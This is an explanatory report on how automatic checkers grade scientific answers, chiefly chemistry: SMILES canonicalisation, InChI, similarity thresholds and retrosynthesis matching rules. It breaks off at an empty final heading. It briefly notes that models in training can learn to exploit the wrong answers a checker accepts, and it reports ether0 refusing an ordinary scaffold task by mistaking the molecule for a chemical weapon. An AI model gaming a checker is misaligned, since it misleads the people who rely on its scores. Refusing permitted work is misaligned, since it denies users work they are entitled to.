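# How reliable are automatic checkers of scientific answers?

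## What does an answer checker do, and what errors can it make?

An answer checker, also called a verifier, grader or judge, is a program or model that decides whether an answer to a question is correct. AI developers rely on checkers because people cannot mark answers fast enough. A benchmark requires a verdict on every answer from every model, and a training run requires several verdicts on each question. In the sciences, the answer may be a molecule, a set of starting materials, a formula, or a prediction of something a laboratory could measure, such as how well a compound dissolves in water.

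A checker's verdicts have two uses. The average verdict over a set of questions is a benchmark score. During training, each verdict serves as a reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, points out that in mathematics the same checkers are used for both, so one fault can distort both the training and the score.

Checkers come in three kinds. A rule-based checker runs fixed code that compares two strings, tests two expressions for algebraic equality, or tests whether a number lies within a set tolerance of the stored reference answer. A language-model checker reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and gives a verdict. A predictor-based checker passes the answer to a trained scientific model, such as a solubility predictor, and bases its verdict on the prediction.

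A single project can need more than one kind of checker. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained a model called ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems. Code compares its predicted reaction products with the recorded ones, a solubility predictor evaluates its attempts to make a molecule more soluble, and plain string matching grades its multiple-choice answers. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, instead trained a language model to judge answers across mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific instruction following, checks answers with rules where it can and uses a language model when a rule does not apply or cannot parse the answer.

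### One answer on its way to a verdict

A retrosynthesis question gives a target molecule and asks what starting materials would make it. Stanford AIMS Lab lists one with the target `COC(=O)c1c(Br)ccc(N)c1C`. This is written in SMILES, a text notation for molecules in which letters are atoms, digits mark where a ring closes, and lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings like benzene's. The reference answer is `COC(=O)c1cccc(N)c1C.O=C1CCC(=O)N1Br`, two molecules separated by a dot. The first is the target without its bromine atom, and the second is N-bromosuccinimide, a standard reagent for adding bromine to such a ring.

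Now suppose a model writes a page of reasoning and ends with `BrN1C(=O)CCC1=O.Cc1c(N)cccc1C(=O)OC`. This answer is correct because it gives the same two molecules as the reference. But it lists them in the opposite order and writes each one starting from a different atom, so almost none of its characters line up with the reference.

The checker first has to extract this answer from the response. ether0 writes its answers between special markers, and Narayanan and colleagues multiply a format score of 1 or 0 by an accuracy score, so correct molecules outside the markers score 0. That score is wrong as a judgment of the chemistry, though the rule may be sensible for training. Small differences in formatting can also cause errors. Xin rewrote mathematical reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. Changes to whitespace and punctuation, such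 as a full stop at the end, caused 93.0% of one checker's failures. A checker cannot simply delete every full stop, because in SMILES a full stop separates molecules.

The checker next parses the characters into an object with atoms and bonds. *MolGVR* (2026), a system that generates molecules from descriptions, does this with RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, and labels anything that fails to parse "invalid SMILES". Many of these failures are real mistakes, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. But a response that reads "N-bromosuccinimide and methyl 3-amino-2-methylbenzoate" also fails, even though it names exactly the right molecules, because a SMILES parser cannot read names. In *ScienceArena* (2026), which gave language models science-olympiad problems, vague descriptions of structures often scored zero too, but there the answers were at fault because the grader could not reconstruct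 a unique molecule from them.

A checker that cannot parse an answer has not shown the answer to be wrong. *AutoVerifier* (2026) abstains in such cases. Xin counts missing verdicts separately from rejections, a distinction that is lost when software records each crash as a zero. One of the four checkers gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites but accepted all the others.

After parsing, the toolkit rewrites each molecule in one standard spelling. This step, called canonicalisation, makes the two very different strings above identical. It should erase differences of spelling and keep differences of chemistry, so whoever writes the checker has to know which is which. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, a general-purpose module of training rewards, includes an exact-answer reward that ignores letter case. Ignoring case is harmless for words, but it would make a checker of SMILES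 strings accept some wrong molecules. For example, `COC(=O)C1CCCC(N)C1C` differs from the left half of the reference answer only in letter case, but it is a different compound because its ring is saturated rather than aromatic.

The checker's last step is to compare the answer with the reference. When a question has one stored molecule, Narayanan and colleagues keep the stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space) in the standard form and accept only identical strings, a method called exact match. *ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, also checks structures as chemical objects before any language model judges them, and *Logos* (2026) compares parsed molecules with the reference to compute a training reward.

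The respelled answer passes exact match. But suppose the model had proposed heating the corresponding bromo acid with methanol, a textbook way to make a methyl ester. This route gives the same product, and nothing in the question rules it out, since the only reagent listed is nitrogen gas, presumably the inert atmosphere in the flask. Exact match still rejects the answer because those are not the stored reactants. For their own retrosynthesis problems, Narayanan and colleagues use a reaction predictor called the Molecular Transformer instead of stored reactants. It predicts what the proposed reactants would produce, and the answer counts as correct if that product is the target and all the reactants are purchasable. The verdict then depends on whether the predictor gets the chemistry right.

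### Counting the errors

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, like the right molecules given by name. A false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts, like the saturated ring. Take 100 invented answers, 60 of them truly correct:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 36 | 40 |
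| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

- The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects: 12/60, or 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts: 4/40, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts: 48/60, or 80%. It always equals one minus the false-negative rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are truly correct: 48/52, or about 92%.
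- J is one minus both error rates: 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70.

A benchmark with this checker would report 52% for a model that deserves 60%.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain J in terms of training rewards. If each accepted answer earns 1 and each rejected answer earns 0, J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives average rewards of 0.80 and 0.10, so its J is 0.70. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything or decides by coin flip has a J of 0, because it rewards correct and wrong answers equally on average. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones. Because J is an average, it does not show which wrong answers the checker accepts, and a model in training may learn to produce those answers.

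Precision depends on the model as well as the checker. If the same checker marks 100 answers from a weaker model that gets only 10 right, it accepts 8 of the 10 correct answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. Precision falls from 92% to 47%, although neither error rate has changed.

Published error rates are not always directly comparable, because papers divide by different totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that, on 500 mathematics answers, a rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model checker made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. It divides each count by 500, which gives the language-model checker a false-positive rate of 33.6%. The definition above divides by the number of wrong answers only. The 81 false negatives were correct answers, so at most 419 of the 500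 were wrong, and the false-positive rate under that definition was at least 40%.

### Errors that a better checker would not fix

An answer may be marked wrong because of an error by the model, the checker or the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit in which experts re-graded benchmark answers, sorts apparent failures into these three groups. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a sound reference. A grader error is a right answer that the checker rejects, mostly because a rule-based checker misses an equivalent form or a different convention. The remaining cases are benchmark errors, which include incorrect reference solutions, inconsistent conditions, ambiguities and missing assumptions. This report calls them "reference errors". Since the audit starts from apparent failures, its grader errors are all false negatives. Finding false positives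 would require a separate search through the accepted answers.

Reference errors can be common. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and finds 16 with an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. The 99 were text-only, exact-match questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the share may not hold for the whole exam. Another question, on metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10<sup>7</sup>, but 10<sup>6</sup> is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it gets no credit. Zheng and colleagues define checking as deciding whether a response is equivalent to the reference answer, so even a language-model checker that handles notation better will reproduce any flaw in the reference.

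The criterion can be at fault even when the checker and the reference are both sound, because a model can reach the reference molecule through invalid reasoning. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models fill in the intermediate steps of chemistry problems and checked those steps with fixed rules. One model predicted the correct product of a reaction but named a different reaction type from the benchmark's. On questions about whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, eight models averaged 86.9% correct final answers, but all the steps matched the reference steps in only 29.9% of cases. So in at least 57% of cases, the final answer was right but at least one step did not match.

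That comparison is strict because one bad field fails the whole chain, and a mismatch might only mean that the model took another valid route. But the rules that need no reference steps, such as whether a string is valid SMILES, gave nearly the same result. On average, about 30% of chains passed them all, so alternative routes probably explain little of the gap. Chemists found a similar problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), labelling 33.0% of 99 solutions from three leading models as shortcuts, though only one chemist labelled each solution.

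Whether a checker is wrong to accept a correct answer reached through flawed steps depends on the purpose of the score. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a choice to make before measuring anything. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, they count such an answer as a false positive. The steps matter to someone who uses the score as evidence that a model understands reactions, but not to someone who only needs a reaction's product.

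Some errors fit more than one category. The checker rejects the methanol route because the reference lists only one of several right answers. This can be seen as a reference error, or equally as a sign that exact match was the wrong criterion for such a question. Better string handling would not help in either case.

### Why mathematics made this look easy

Much of the work on automatic checking comes from mathematics, where checkers look especially reliable because a typical question has one short, exact answer that nobody had to measure. Gupta and Joshi write that rewards based on such checks are appealing because they are cheap and need no human annotation, and because many researchers assumed that a model could hardly game them.

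Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular rule-based checkers on four mathematical datasets. Precision was about 0.99 or higher throughout, and recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The checkers therefore rejected up to about a fifth of the correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. On a dataset of general science questions (with some finance mixed in), the same checkers kept a precision of at least 0.98, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. The language model GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample. These results cover scientific answers, but not molecules.

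Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to more diverse and less structured answers. Science has many notations for the same object. A molecule has a name, a drawing and many possible SMILES strings, and a physical quantity has a unit. Some answers are equivalent only in the context of the question. In an example from *AutoVerifier*, the reference answer for a torque is 6.79 N m and the response is 6.79, which is correct only because the question asks for newton metres.

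Many scientific questions also have several right answers. If the task is to propose any molecule with a given formula, a checker can test the formula directly, without a reference answer. Checking is harder when there is one recorded answer but the question doesn't give enough information to determine it. For example, Narayanan and colleagues ask for the structure of a natural compound from its formula and some facts about the organism that makes it. They accept any molecule with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the recorded one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared structural fragments. This avoids rejecting some defensible guesses, but it also accepts molecules that are not the compound.

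The reference answer is often a measurement. A solubility or a reaction yield tends to come out slightly different when another laboratory repeats the experiment, so a checker has to accept answers within some tolerance of the reference. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training rewards that score numerical answers with fixed error scales or tolerances. In mathematics, a tolerance can be a mistake. Xin found a checker that accepts 10,001 where the reference is 10,000, because the two differ by only 0.01%. For a measured quantity, those two numbers may well be the same result. But if two careful measurements of one compound differ by more than the tolerance, a model that predicts one of them perfectly will be marked wrong when the other is the reference.

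## When do two strings describe the same molecule?

A checker needs to allow some tolerance when the answer is a measured solubility, but not when it is a molecular structure, which either is the reference molecule or isn't. But the same molecule can be written in different ways, and chemists sometimes disagree about whether two written forms represent the same molecule.

### One molecule, many strings

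Chemistry software treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. A SMILES string records a walk through that graph. Two adjacent letters usually mean a single bond, `=` marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a side branch, and matching digits close a ring. The string omits most hydrogens because their number can be worked out from how many bonds each element normally forms.

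The walk can start at any atom and take the branches in any order, so nearly every molecule has several valid strings. Ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen. Starting from the end carbon gives `CCO`, from the oxygen `OCC`, and from the middle carbon `C(O)C`. *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* (O'Boyle, 2012) lists less obvious ones, including `C1.C12.O2`, where matching digits indicate bonds between atoms that the dots seem to separate.

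If the reference answer is `CCO`, a checker that compares characters rejects every other spelling of ethanol, and each rejection is a false negative. Canonicalisation prevents this by always writing a molecule's atoms in the same order. The program first numbers the atoms in a way that doesn't depend on their order in the input. In O'Boyle's method, ethanol's end carbon gets 1, the middle carbon 2 and the oxygen 3. The program then writes the string starting from the lowest-numbered atom, so every spelling of ethanol comes out as `CCO`. Where a molecule branches, the program follows double and triple bonds before single ones, and lower-numbered atoms before higher-numbered ones.

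The same step lets the checker accept correct answers that are written less tidily. One question in Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemCoTBench*, which lists benchmark results item by item, asks for a molecule's scaffold, meaning its rings and the links between them without the side chains. The stored answer is `O=C(c1ccccc1)N1CCCC(Nc2ccccc2)C1`. The language model Claude 3.7 wrote `c1ccc(cc1)C(=O)N1CCCC(Nc2ccc(cc2))C1`, and the checker correctly accepted it.

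There is no standard canonical SMILES, however. David Weininger, who created the notation in 1986, helped to publish a canonicalisation procedure, but it left out stereochemistry. O’Boyle writes that the makers of chemistry toolkits then each developed a different procedure. A checker therefore has to run the reference and the response through the same program. If it canonicalises only the response, and the reference came from another toolkit, correct answers will be marked wrong.

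How a molecule is written also affects the models' accuracy. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek et al., 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about molecular structure, tested models on the same questions with the same molecules written as different strings. The ten best models all became less accurate.

### How often does the software fail?

InChI, the International Chemical Identifier, avoids the disagreement between toolkits because one official program generates it. An InChI describes a molecule in layers. Ethanol's, `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3`, gives the formula, then the chain of atoms 1, 2 and 3, then the hydrogens (one on atom 3, two on atom 2 and three on atom 1). A model can still answer in SMILES, since the checker can convert both the answer and the reference to InChI before comparing them.

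Researchers have tested both notations by shuffling the order of a molecule's atoms and checking whether the output changes. Any change could make a checker reject a correct answer. O'Boyle tested 1,142,974 compounds from ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, shuffling each ten times. The canonical SMILES from the Open Babel toolkit failed for 187 of them, or about 1 in 6,100. In *InChI version 1.06*, Goodman, Pletnev and colleagues (2021) tested 111,476,790 structures from the PubChem database, shuffling each sixteen times. The InChI changed for 547, about 1 in 204,000, and most of those molecules carried a net charge.

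These rates come from different databases, and O'Boyle's are for a 2012 version of Open Babel, not RDKit. Language models may also write stranger molecules than those in databases. Even so, failures this rare would barely change the score on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

Mixing programs is riskier. When O'Boyle took the atom numbers from InChI and wrote the SMILES with Open Babel, failures rose to 2,435, mainly because the two programs did not always assign stereochemistry to the same atoms and double bonds. Software updates can also cause mismatches. Goodman and colleagues found 6,524 PubChem structures whose InChI differed between versions 1.05 and 1.06, so regenerating the reference InChI is safer than relying on a stored one.

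They also looked for the opposite fault, one InChI for two different molecules. They found it only in molecules whose sole difference is where hydrogens sit on atoms other than carbon. InChI merges many such pairs by design.

### Which differences should count?

Even when the software works perfectly, someone has to decide which differences matter. The table shows how RDKit's canonical SMILES and the standard InChI treat some pairs of strings.

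| Pair of strings | What differs | Canonical SMILES | Standard InChI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `C[C@H](O)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](O)C(=O)O` | Mirror-image forms of lactic acid | Different | Different |
| `Oc1ccccn1` and `O=c1cccc[nH]1` | Hydrogen on oxygen or on nitrogen | Different | Same |
| `CC(=O)C` and `CC(O)=C` | Hydrogen on carbon or on oxygen | Different | Different |
| `CC(=O)O` and `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]` | Acetic acid or its sodium salt | Different | Different |
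| `CCn1cc[n+](C)c1` and `CC[n+]1ccn(C)c1` | Which nitrogen carries the written charge | Different | Same |
| `c1ccccc1` and `C1=CC=CC=C1` | Notation for benzene's ring | Same | Same |
| `ClC(Cl)Cl` and `[2H]C(Cl)(Cl)Cl` | Ordinary hydrogen or deuterium | Different | Different |

Lactic acid has a carbon with four different neighbours, which can sit around it in two mirror-image arrangements. Human muscle makes the L form, `C[C@H](O)C(=O)O`. Changing `@` to `@@` in that string gives the D form. The marks cannot be compared by eye, because their meaning depends on the order in which the string lists the neighbours. For example, `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)O` is also the L form, because it has `@@` but lists the last two neighbours in the opposite order. Bartmann and colleagues saw language models make mistakes here by reading the handedness off the `@` marks instead of working it out.

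A checker that deletes stereochemistry marks will accept D-lactic acid when the answer is L-lactic acid, a false positive. A checker that keeps them, as Narayanan and colleagues' exact-match check does, will reject `CC(O)C(=O)O`, which doesn't specify handedness. That is fair if the question asks for the L form. If the question only says "lactic acid" and the reference happens to be the L form, the rejection is a false negative. *ActivityFinder* (Ehmki, Gutermuth and colleagues, 2026), which matches compounds in protein crystal structures to laboratory measurements, stores strings both with and without stereochemistry so that users can see how closely two records agree. A checker could do the same.

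InChI notation leaves out some stereochemistry. It does not distinguish between atropisomers, molecules whose handedness comes from a bond that cannot rotate freely, so a checker that compares InChIs would accept the wrong atropisomer.

Tautomers are forms of a compound that interconvert when a hydrogen moves from one atom to another. For example, 2-hydroxypyridine has the hydrogen on its oxygen, and 2-pyridone has it on its nitrogen. Chemists often cannot separate such forms, but the difference can matter in a reaction mechanism. 2-Hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone have different canonical SMILES, so comparing those strings causes a false negative if the question is about the substance and the model writes a different form from the reference answer. *International chemical identifier for reactions (RInChI)* gives this pair as an example of two structures that share a standard InChI. Comparing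 InChIs would therefore cause a false positive if the question asks which form is more stable and the model picks the wrong one.

InChI merges only some tautomers. *Machine-Readable Structural Information Is Essential for Natural Products Research* counts 16 tautomers of guanine, one of the bases in DNA, that have different SMILES but the same InChI. But *Translating the InChI* reports that the standard InChI does not merge keto and enol forms, which differ in whether a hydrogen is on carbon or oxygen, as in the acetone pair in the table. *InChI* describes another compound that gets two identifiers, depending on whether it is drawn as pyridin-2-ol N-oxide or as N-hydroxypyridin-2(1H)-one. Switching from SMILES to InChI would therefore remove only some false negatives.

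It is hard to tell how many questions this affects. *PubChem chemical structure standardization* cites estimates that between 0.5% and more than 67% of the structures in a database have this kind of ambiguity. Reference answers can have the same problem. *Revisiting Five Years of CASMI Contests with EPA Identification Tools* examined the answer lists of a chemical identification contest and found 4-hydroxybenzotriazole stored as its keto tautomer. A contestant who submitted the structure the name describes would not match that entry.

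Merging can hide differences between compounds in a database. *On InChI and evaluating the quality of cross-reference links* found 459 collisions between InChIs in ChEBI, a database of biologically relevant compounds, but only 62 with an extended form of the identifier. Most of the colliding entries therefore seem to differ in some detail that the standard InChI leaves out.

Charges raise a similar problem. In the imidazolium ion in the table, the positive charge is spread over two nitrogens, but a SMILES string has to put it on one of them. Canonical SMILES treats the two choices as different molecules, so a correct answer can fail. An acid and its charged form, however, do differ by a hydrogen. Ehmki and colleagues convert every compound to one standard charge state and one standard tautomer, which makes sense for linking records of the same drug. But a checker that did this would accept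 the wrong form when a question asks which one exists in blood.

They also strip salts by keeping only the largest component of each string. If the question is about a drug and the reference is its hydrochloride, this prevents a false negative. In retrosynthesis, it would let wrong answers pass. The reference answer in the earlier example consists of an ester and the smaller N-bromosuccinimide. After stripping, only the ester would remain, so a model could pass by pairing it with any smaller molecule.

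A checker that keeps every component of an answer can accept extra molecules. When asked to make a molecule more soluble, Claude 3.7 gave an answer ending in `.O.O`, which adds two separate water molecules, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists the answer as correct. The answer also added a hydroxyl group to the original molecule, so the water may not be why it passed, but the checker still accepted three molecules when the task asked for one. Narayanan and colleagues did not allow ether0 to answer with mixtures, except to include ions that balance a charge.

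Aromaticity is mostly a matter of notation. Chemists can write benzene with alternating double bonds or with lower-case aromatic atoms, and a checker that doesn't convert between the two will reject correct answers. RDKit converts them, and Bartmann and colleagues confirm that their checker gives the same results for both. Toolkits disagree about which rings are aromatic in some cases, which is another reason to use one program throughout. A rule that treated every ring of alternating bonds as aromatic would accept some wrong answers, because in some rings, such as cyclooctatetraene's, the double bonds stay in place and their positions can distinguish two compounds.

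Isotopes rarely matter to a drug's activity, so Ehmki and colleagues replace each one with the element's most common isotope. But a chemist who needs deuterated chloroform as a solvent for nuclear magnetic resonance can't use ordinary chloroform, which a checker that ignores isotopes would accept. Keeping isotope labels causes a false negative only if the reference answer includes one that the question didn't mention.

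Some strings do not parse. `CC(OC` lacks a closing parenthesis. Adding one after the oxygen gives propan-2-ol, a common disinfectant, and adding it at the end gives methoxyethane, an ether. A checker that tries repairs until one matches the reference answer would credit the model with a molecule it did not write, while a checker that rejects the string may mark an answer wrong for a one-character error. A refusal also fails to parse. ether0 refused to extract the scaffold in the item above because it took the molecule for a chemical weapon, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists the refusal as an ordinary wrong answer.

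On MolecularIQ, the best models often scored 80–90% for giving an answer of the right type, such as a valid SMILES string or a whole number. Their accuracy was much lower, so most of their failures were well-formed but wrong answers. Models with extra training in chemistry gave the right type of answer less often than the models they started from, by 18 percentage points on average, so a strict parser would lower their measured accuracy more.

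### Does a near miss deserve credit?

A checker can also measure how close an answer is to the reference and accept anything above a threshold. The crudest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. `CCO`, which is ethanol, is one edit away from `CO`, which is methanol, a poison, but two edits away from `OCC`, another way to write ethanol. Canonicalising both strings first makes the two spellings of ethanol identical, but methanol is still only one edit away.

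Text-overlap scores have the same weakness. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of symbols that two strings share, and the strings for the two forms of lactic acid share nearly all of theirs. These scores may show that a model is learning to write SMILES, but they can't establish that it named the right compound.

Fingerprint similarity at least compares structures. The ECFP4 fingerprint lists the fragments around each atom: the atom alone, the atom with its direct neighbours, and everything within two bonds. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either one. If the molecules have *a* and *b* fragments and share *c*, it is

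*T* = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

Suppose the reference and the answer have 50 fragments each. Narayanan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7 for ether0's structure-elucidation questions, so the answer passes if the two share 42 fragments (42/58 is about 0.72) and fails if they share 41. Up to eight of the answer's 50 fragments can therefore be wrong. A change at one spot in a large molecule can easily affect eight or fewer, because it leaves every fragment more than two bonds away unchanged.

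A higher threshold would not solve the problem, because different molecules can score 1. Oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil, and vaccenic acid, which many bacteria make, both have the formula C<sub>18</sub>H<sub>34</sub>O<sub>2</sub>. Each is a chain of 18 carbons with one double bond, which starts at the ninth carbon in oleic acid and the eleventh in vaccenic acid. In both, the double bond is too far from the ends of the chain for any fragment to include both it and an end, so the two lists of fragments are identical and *T* is exactly 1. Mirror-image molecules also score 1 unless the programmer switches on an option for stereochemistry.

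The measure can also be too strict. The tautomers 2-hydroxypyridine and 2-pyridone are so small that moving one hydrogen changes most of their fragments, and their similarity is only about 0.2. A checker with a threshold of 0.7 would reject one when the other is the right answer, although it would accept one fatty acid in place of another.

Other uses of Tanimoto similarity suggest that a value of 0.7 means two molecules are related, not that they are the same. Bartmann and colleagues use that threshold to group related molecules, so that their hardest test questions come from groups absent from the training set. Narayanan and colleagues use the measure to find similar molecules that serve as plausible wrong options in ether0's multiple-choice questions.

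The threshold is still defensible in elucidation, where proposing a close relative of the correct molecule shows real knowledge. During one stage of training, Narayanan and colleagues gave half credit to answers that had the right formula but missed the other conditions. But they do not measure what the threshold of 0.7 admits, so ether0's score on this task combines near misses and correct identifications in unknown proportions. Reporting the exact matches separately would show how many there are of each.

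### Many right answers, no reference

Code can also check conditions other than a molecular formula without a reference answer. About a third of the 5,111 questions in MolecularIQ are of this kind. One asks for a molecule with exactly five S-type stereocentres and exactly five saturated rings. The checker uses RDKit to count both features in the model's proposed molecule, and accepts it only if both counts are right. Each set of conditions comes from a real molecule, so at least one answer exists.

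The best of 38 open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded on 53.7% of these generation tasks. Models did much worse when few molecules in the database met the conditions. A question with many right answers can be easy to answer correctly without much understanding.

This design removes the false negatives that come from an incomplete list of answers, but it makes the verdict depend on definitions. Chemists and toolkits do not always agree on which atoms can accept a hydrogen bond or which rings are aromatic, and MolecularIQ uses RDKit's definitions. When Bartmann and colleagues tested their code on 10,000 molecules, its results were always consistent with one another, but this does not show that a chemist would count the same way.

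The conditions also have to cover everything the questioner wants. Narayanan and colleagues illustrate their formula task with C<sub>3</sub>H<sub>10</sub>O<sub>2</sub>, which is probably a slip, because a single ordinary molecule with three carbons and two oxygens can have at most eight hydrogens. But `CO.CCO`, a mixture of methanol and ethanol, has that formula. A checker that only counted atoms would accept it, so a rule against mixtures matters even in a task this simple.

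The first version of ChemCoTBench applies similar checks to edits. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 1,144 items, on which RDKit-based code counts features, tests for functional groups, compares scaffolds or checks whether a property improved enough. Claude 3.7 averaged 53% and ether0 29%, but both averages combine exact matches with much looser tests. Bartmann and colleagues criticise the benchmark for using patent reactions that models may have seen in training. They also criticise its reliance on language-model judges, whose verdicts can vary, though the scores in Stanford's listing come from the code.

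Tests for functional groups need careful definitions. One editing item asks the model to remove a hydroxyl group, which is an oxygen with a hydrogen, and add a carboxyl group, which also contains an oxygen with a hydrogen. If the checker's pattern for hydroxyl is too broad, it counts as many hydroxyls after a correct edit as before and rejects the answer. Claude 3.7 replaced the alcohol with an acid, but the listing marks its answer incorrect. The listing also garbles the answer's stereochemistry, so the error may have been there instead.

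## How is a proposed reaction checked when several answers are right?

A toolkit can count the hydroxyl groups in a proposed molecule but can't determine whether two compounds will react, so checkers of reactions rely mostly on records of what chemists have done. How well this works depends on the direction of the question. If the question gives the reactants and asks for the product, there is usually one main product, which is in the record. Retrosynthesis asks for the reactants, and chemists can make most targets from several different sets. In *When Single Answer Is Not Enough*, a paper from the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026) point out that most single-step retrosynthesis benchmarks use the USPTO-50K test set. It has about 5,000 reactions from US patents and usually stores only one set of reactants for each product.

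In ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, eight language models averaged 36% on predicting products and 14% on retrosynthesis. Retrosynthesis may be harder, but some of the gap could come from good answers being marked wrong because they differ from the recorded one, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

### One amide, several recipes

Suppose the record makes the amide N-benzylacetamide, `CC(=O)NCc1ccccc1`, from acetyl chloride, `CC(=O)Cl`, and benzylamine, `NCc1ccccc1`. A chemist could instead use acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, with a coupling reagent that helps the acid react with the amine. Exact match accepts the chloride and rejects the acid. *Quantifying the failure modes of current one-step retrosynthesis models* (Tran, Roh and Coley, 2026) lists acids swapped for their derivatives among the typical differences between predicted and recorded reactants.

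Most papers report top-*k* exact match. The model ranks its proposed reactant sets, and it succeeds on a target if the recorded set is among the first *k*. A model that lists the acid first and the chloride second fails at *k* = 1 and passes at *k* = 2. A larger *k* removes some false negatives, but nobody checks the other proposals on the list, which may be nonsense. Exact match is still the standard measure, and *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) reports an exact-match score of 0.72 on USPTO-50K.

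Largest-fragment match, or MaxFrag, compares only the largest molecule in each set. It was designed to cope with patent records that are unclear about reagents. In the amide example, the largest molecule is benzylamine, so the answer with acetic acid passes. But an answer of benzylamine alone also passes, even though it includes nothing to supply the other half of the amide. Tran and colleagues warn about such false positives.

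Synthon accuracy relaxes the check in a different way. The checker takes the proposed and reference reactants, deletes every atom that does not end up in the product, and compares what is left. If the product is an amide made from benzylamine, acetyl chloride loses its chlorine and acetic acid loses an oxygen, so both leave the same acetyl fragment and count as a match. Acetone also leaves that fragment after losing a methyl group, so the checker accepts it even though acetone and benzylamine do not give an amide.

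| Proposed reactants | Exact match | Largest fragment | Synthon | Does the chemistry work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acetyl chloride and benzylamine | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Acetic acid and benzylamine | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Yes, with a coupling reagent |
| Benzylamine alone | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| Acetone and benzylamine | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | No |
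| Acetonitrile and benzyl alcohol | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Yes, in strong acid |

The last row is a Ritter reaction, a known reaction type that forms a different bond from the one in the record. Any checker that compares answers only with this record would reject it.

### What belongs to the answer?

Exact match also rejects an answer that has the right acid and amine but omits a coupling reagent listed in the reference. *SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a retrosynthesis system from the company XtalPi, avoids this by removing reagents, solvents and salts from both the prediction and the reference before comparing them. But some reagents, such as the N-bromosuccinimide in the earlier bromination example, supply atoms to the product. Removing those would let wrong answers pass, just as stripping salts can.

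Tran and colleagues tested how much several such choices affect measured accuracy. They trained five models on three reaction databases and kept all reactions from the same document in the same data split, so that near copies of test reactions would not appear in training. Ignoring stereochemistry raised top-10 accuracy by 2–3 percentage points, and comparing synthons instead of whole reactants raised it by 12–15 points.

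Ignoring stereochemistry had a small effect on average across all reactions, but a larger one for reactions that change the stereochemistry. It also made the checker accept some plainly wrong answers. In one case, a model proposed the mirror image of the recorded reactant. The reaction does not invert that centre, so the answer would give the wrong form of the product.

Some records also combine two reactions, such as an amide coupling followed by the removal of a protecting group. A model that proposes only the second reaction is marked wrong, even if it would propose the first one next. Tran and colleagues fed each model's largest proposed reactant back into the model and accepted the result if it contained all the recorded compounds. This second pass raised top-5 accuracy by 6–17 points over a single pass under the same rule. The gains from the different relaxations overlap, so they can't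 be added together, but the choice of matching rule alone can change a model's score by more than 10 points.

### How much good chemistry does exact match reject?

In *ReTRACE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten retrosynthesis engines on 50,000 reactions from USPTO-50K. They checked whether each engine's first answer matched the record, ignoring stereochemistry, and whether it passed an audit by a language model told to look for faults. For every engine, far more answers passed the audit than matched the record.

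The comparison suggests many false negatives, but it does not give their rate, because the audit can also accept reactions that would fail. The engines had also trained on some of the same reactions, which probably helped them match the record, so the gap could be wider on unfamiliar reactions.

When the engines were pooled, the recorded reactants appeared in at least one engine's top ten for 98.6% of the reactions. This test is generous, since ten engines can offer up to 100 proposals per reaction and the reactions overlap with the engines' training data. Agreement between engines may be more useful to a checker. In routes planned for 190 targets, 98.2% of the steps proposed by exactly two engines passed the audit, while 28.6% of the steps proposed by only one engine failed. Checking for agreement requires no reference answer, but engines trained on the same patents may share mistakes.

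### Can a checker do without the record?

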